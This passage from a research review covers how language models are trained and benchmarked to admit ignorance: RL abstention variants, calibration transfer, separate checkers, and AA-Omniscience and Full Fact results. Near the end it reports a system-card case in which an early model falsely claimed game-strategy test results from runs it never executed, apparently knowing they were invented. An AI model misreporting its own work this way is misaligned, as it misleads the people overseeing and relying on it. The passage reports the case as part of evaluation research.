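All four reinforcement learning variants did much better than the original model did when following a stated threshold, so training had made it more cautious. The differences between the variants were inconsistent. Matching the penalty to the stated threshold gained 5.1 and 7.5 points per 100 questions with two seeds but lost 1.9 with the third. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by only about two percentage points, even in the variant whose penalty never changed.

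The way training compares replies may explain part of this. If all eight replies attempt an answer, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels the reduction. The model learns how a threshold lowers the reward for answering only from groups that contain both answers and refusals.

The study doesn't show that selectors are better than reinforcement learning in general. Each reinforcement learning run was very small, using 504 questions and taking about two hours on one machine. The selector had four times as many questions and a different kind of training. The planned statistical tests compared the variants with each other and the selector with filters, but not the selector with a trained model.

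### Transfer to other questions

Every method in the table scored below zero on NQ-Open, so declining every question would have been better. Some of the shortfall came from the automatic grader, which required an exact match with a listed answer. A review of 150 replies from both question sets found 40 correct answers that it had marked wrong. Correcting the reviewed replies raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.40 points per 100 questions, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The selector may therefore do about as well on NQ-Open as declining every question, but nothing suggests that it does better.

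When the questions changed, the selector's calibration suffered more than its discrimination. On NQ-Open, it had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.65 for P(True). But at the 85% threshold, 34% of the answers it let through were wrong, above the 15% error rate at which the score breaks even. Rescaling the selector on some graded NQ-Open questions might have helped, but an operator who doesn't know what users will ask can't do the equivalent.

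Wu, Liu and colleagues' model has the same problem after a larger change of subject, from mathematics to the obscure facts in SimpleQA. The points in this table are calculated from the study's figures for a threshold of 50%, where a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains.

| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | AUROC | Points per question | SimpleQA accuracy | AUROC | Points per question |
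|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 29.1% | 0.72 | −0.37 | 6.2% | 0.56 | −0.80 |
| Trained to state confidence | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 5.8% | 0.70 | −0.40 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.18 | 3.1% | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| GPT-5, no special training | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.40 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.17 |

Wu, Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects. Training on mathematics made the model better at recognising its factual errors, even though it had learned no new facts. But its calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.46. Fewer than 6% of its answers were right, and it gave so many wrong answers with over 50% confidence that it scored far below the baseline of always abstaining.

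Averages over several data sets can hide such failures. After training on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.34 on SimpleQA, and its AUROC on graduate-level science questions was only 0.55. On the easy questions of CommonsenseQA, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning seemed better calibrated than the one trained with RLCR, because it was almost always highly confident and happened to be right on 91% of them.

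Other studies also suggest that transfer depends on how similar the tasks are. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence signals in models' internal activity carried over between data sets that need similar reasoning, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Stated confidence transferred better in *CALIBER* (2026), where training on mathematics improved calibration on trivia and science questions, though competing methods were sometimes slightly better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

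More varied training may help. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trained a separate calibrator on seven data sets covering facts, science and mathematics. The calibrator gave the best calibration of the methods tested on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents that was not in its training data.

### Whether a separate checker gives self-knowledge

Terven and colleagues' selector reads only a question and a proposed answer. It could score answers written by a person or another model, so its success doesn't show that Qwen3-14B recognises its own limits. The selector may have learned which answers look wrong, whoever gives them. A direct test would be to train one selector on Qwen's answers and another on a different model's, then compare how well they judge Qwen's answers. Moon made a similar comparison with OLMo 3, which was trained to decline, and found that it gained nothing from learning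 with its own P(True) instead of another model's.

Damani and colleagues trained one classifier on a model's solutions alone and another on solutions accompanied by the model's own analysis of its uncertainty. When the classifiers had 7 billion weights, they did about equally well, so a classifier of that size could get the same information from the solution alone. The analysis helped only smaller classifiers.

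Ni and colleagues' network can more plausibly be said to monitor the model, because it reads the model's internal activity. Nelson and Narens's scheme does not require the meta-level and the object-level to share parts, so a model and such a network could together count as a system that monitors itself. The model alone would not, because, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge, their method does not directly improve the confidence that the model states.

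When someone asks a short factual question, it makes little difference whether the model or a separate checker withholds a wrong answer. It matters more when the model has to act on its uncertainty partway through a task, for example by searching before it commits to a plan, because a checker that scores only finished answers can't help with that decision.

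## How often released models admit they do not know

Researchers tried most of these training methods on small open models. Much of the evidence about the models that companies release to the public comes from benchmarks that outsiders run on the finished models. These benchmarks measure how often a model declines to answer and how often it is wrong, but they reveal little about why.

One of them, AA-Omniscience, comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Unlike most benchmarks, it deducts points for wrong answers.

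### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the benchmark, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, revised or removed ambiguous ones, and kept those that were hard for leading models. Every question had a short, exact answer. For example, one asked for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer was 24.8 million Btu per short ton.

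The models answer from memory, without searching. They are invited to admit when they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer, but they aren't given a scoring rule. Another language model then grades each reply as right, wrong, partly right or not attempted. For the coal question, "28.0" is wrong and "25" is partly right. A reply that admits ignorance and then mentions some possibilities counts as not attempted, so it neither gains nor loses points, even if one of the possibilities is correct.

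The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Refusals and partly correct answers score 0. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a correct one raises it, so Chow's threshold is 50%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not correct, including refusals.

Suppose two models each face 100 questions.

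| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 5 |
| Wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Declined | 36 | 94 |
| Hallucination rate | 4/40 = 10% | 1/95 = about 1% |
| Net score | 56 | 4 |
| Errors among answers given | 6% | 17% |

B has a far lower hallucination rate than A because it answers almost no questions, and the few answers it gives are less reliable than A's. A low rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is reliable.

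The Decoder reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on the first version. This means that when the model failed to give a right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining or being partly right. The rate doesn't measure the share of all its answers that were wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro still ranked first because it answered enough questions correctly.

If r is the share of questions a model gets right and h is its hallucination rate, it gets h(1 − r) of all questions wrong, so

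net score = 100 × [r − h(1 − r)].

Any two of these figures give the third, which helps when a leaderboard reports only some of them.

### The results in 2025 and 2026

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A system that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the metric and suggest deducting only half a point for an error. A model would then score above 0 if more than a third of its attempted answers were right, but declining everything would still score 0. The low ranking of most models seems to be a meaningful result rather than a flaw in the metric. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, their answers were on balance no more useful than declining every question.

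Artificial Analysis' benchmark announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate. Yet Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, and more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Haiku resembled Model B but declined to answer less often.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives much higher scores for the newest models. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, answering 68% of all questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

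The table compares some of these models per 100 questions. The rest follows from the published figures and the formula above. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
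| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, then added new ones, leaving 3,000 questions, half the original number. It also changed the model that grades the replies. Most models score lower on v1.1 than on the original, so easier questions can't explain the higher scores at the top. But the original questions may have been unusually hard for the models of 2025, because leading models of the time helped select them.

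Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon reached similar net scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus had a year earlier, so its much better score comes from answering more questions correctly, and there is no sign that it is more likely to admit ignorance. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right than Fable 5.1 but makes less than a quarter as many errors. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, so behaviour changed greatly between the two Gemini models, even allowing for the new questions.

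Gemini 4 Argon goes further in the same direction. Its net score isn't among the three highest, so it must be 46 or less. Since its hallucination rate is 4%, the best on the leaderboard, it got at most about half the questions right and declined or was only partly right on at least about half. A user would get fewer right answers from it than from Carbon.

### Which model is better depends on the cost of an error

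The net score deducts one point for each error. Someone who wants a best guess and loses nothing if it is wrong should prefer Fable 5.1, which answers about nine more questions in every hundred correctly than Carbon does. Carbon scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds about half a point.

With a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a threshold of 75%, Carbon would average about 0.45 points per question and Fable 5.1 about 0.02. With a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a threshold of 90%, Carbon would average about 0.17, while Fable 5.1 would lose 1.3 points per question. Carbon therefore beats the always-abstain baseline even at the 90% threshold, where the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested all fell well below it. The comparison is loose, since those models answered different questions and were told the penalty. Carbon's scores also don't show that it would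 adjust if a user stated a different threshold.

*The Decoder* describes a milder version of the same trade-off on FACTS, a factuality test from Google. OpenAI's GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and got 64.3% of the rest right, while the older o3 declined 1.9% and got 58.2% of the rest right. Across all questions, o3 gave slightly more right answers than GPT-5 (57% compared with 56%) but also more wrong ones (41% compared with 31%).

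Artificial Analysis now gives some weight to declining in its main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. This is a small step towards what Kalai and colleagues proposed, since a developer who wants to top a general ranking can no longer ignore wrong guesses. But a system that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0 and earn the full 5%, even though its net score would be 0. The index relies on the accuracy component, where such a system would score 0, to discourage this.

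### Whether models decline the right questions

A model could get a low error rate by declining questions indiscriminately. AA-Omniscience doesn't make models guess at the questions they declined, but the published figures allow a rough check. About 93% of Carbon's answers were right (59 out of 63, counting partly right answers as declined). If it had declined questions at random, it would have got about 93% of the declined ones right too. That is implausible, because the most accurate model on the test got 68% right and could have reached at most 78% even if it had known every answer it withheld. Carbon must therefore have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong.

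The check does not show how Carbon selected the questions it declined. Carbon may have some signal of its own uncertainty, or it may have learned, like OLMo 3 in Moon's experiment, that certain kinds of question are usually too hard. Distinguishing the two in a released model would require getting answers to the declined questions from that model and from others, to see whether it declines the questions it would get wrong itself or those that models in general get wrong.

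All questions in AA-Omniscience have answers, so a model cannot use the shortcut of recognising that a question is unanswerable, as it could on much of AbstentionBench. Success on one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about performance on the other.

The leading model also differed by subject in the 2025 results, with Claude 4.1 Opus ahead in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Larger open models answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, outscored larger and newer versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less often.

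### A developer's own account

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share weights and differ only in their safeguards. On the published AA-Omniscience questions, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was lower by less than the margin of error, so the two increases must have been about equal.

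A newer and more capable model therefore isn't always more willing to admit ignorance. Anthropic's discussion of the result doesn't explain the change, and the cause can't be determined from the scores alone. The model may have learned more facts, its later training may have given more reward for attempting an answer, or it may have become more confident for some other reason. Any of these would lead to fewer refusals. The scores also don't show why the hallucination rates of Google's models fell. Finding the cause would require comparing two copies of a model that differ in only one part of their training, as Wei and colleagues did with Llama.

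Anthropic's figures also show how much a score depends on the questions. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale, while Fable 5.1 scored 46 on v1.1. The system card came out a month before v1.1, so it used the older published questions. The two models have identical weights, so the gap can't come from a difference in knowledge, though different settings may have contributed.

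The system card also covers tests of false statements that have little to do with ignorance. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to contradict its stated beliefs when its instructions called for it, for example by writing that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, it recognised that such claims were false but judged that they did little harm.

In another case, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no means of running code. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences, and at the words of the false report, the tool's output described an invented experiment. These descriptions come from a trained network and could be wrong. If they are right, the model registered that the experiment was invented but reported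 it anyway, which is a failure of control rather than monitoring, and a benchmark of factual questions would not have detected it. A model can also improve on one kind of false statement without improving on another. Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers to factual questions than Mythos 5, but Anthropic found it less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

### Chatbots in everyday use

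In AA-Omniscience, models are invited to admit ignorance, asked for short answers and forbidden to search. Chatbot users seldom set any of these conditions, and in Moon's experiments small changes in wording had a larger effect than the stated threshold on how often models declined to answer. A hallucination rate of 4% on the benchmark therefore does not predict how the same model will behave in an ordinary conversation.

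*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, comes closer to everyday use. The charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then examined by hand repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They judged whether the answers were accurate, up to date and consistent, and whether the chatbots expressed uncertainty and recognised when their knowledge might be out of date.

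The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive ones. Most of the recurring mistakes were ones that a simple "I don't know" would not have fixed. Chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several treated rules that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland as if they were the same everywhere. In such cases, the useful response is a partial answer that states what the chatbot knows and the date or place it applies to, but a benchmark that grades short answers cannot give credit for this.

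Asking a chatbot the same question every day can also reveal unstable knowledge that a single test would miss. A chatbot may be right on Monday and wrong on Sunday, the kind of instability that Kumaran and colleagues measured in GPT-4o. A user who asks once sees only one of the answers, often with no sign that the next might differ. However, answers may also change because the chatbot was updated or new pages appeared on the web, so inconsistency alone doesn't prove that the model was unsure.

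In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims that were circulating online and identified 39 major errors in the first five months. Most of the models it asked wrongly said that an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window was a real photograph. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, but gaining a source is different from learning to recognise that they lacked one. The count of 39 can't be compared with the percentages from AA-Omniscience, because it isn't an error rate and Full Fact chose claims that were likely to mislead. The trial does show how chatbots can fail on very recent events, when their training can't contain the answer and, for the first few days, the web may not contain a reliable one either.
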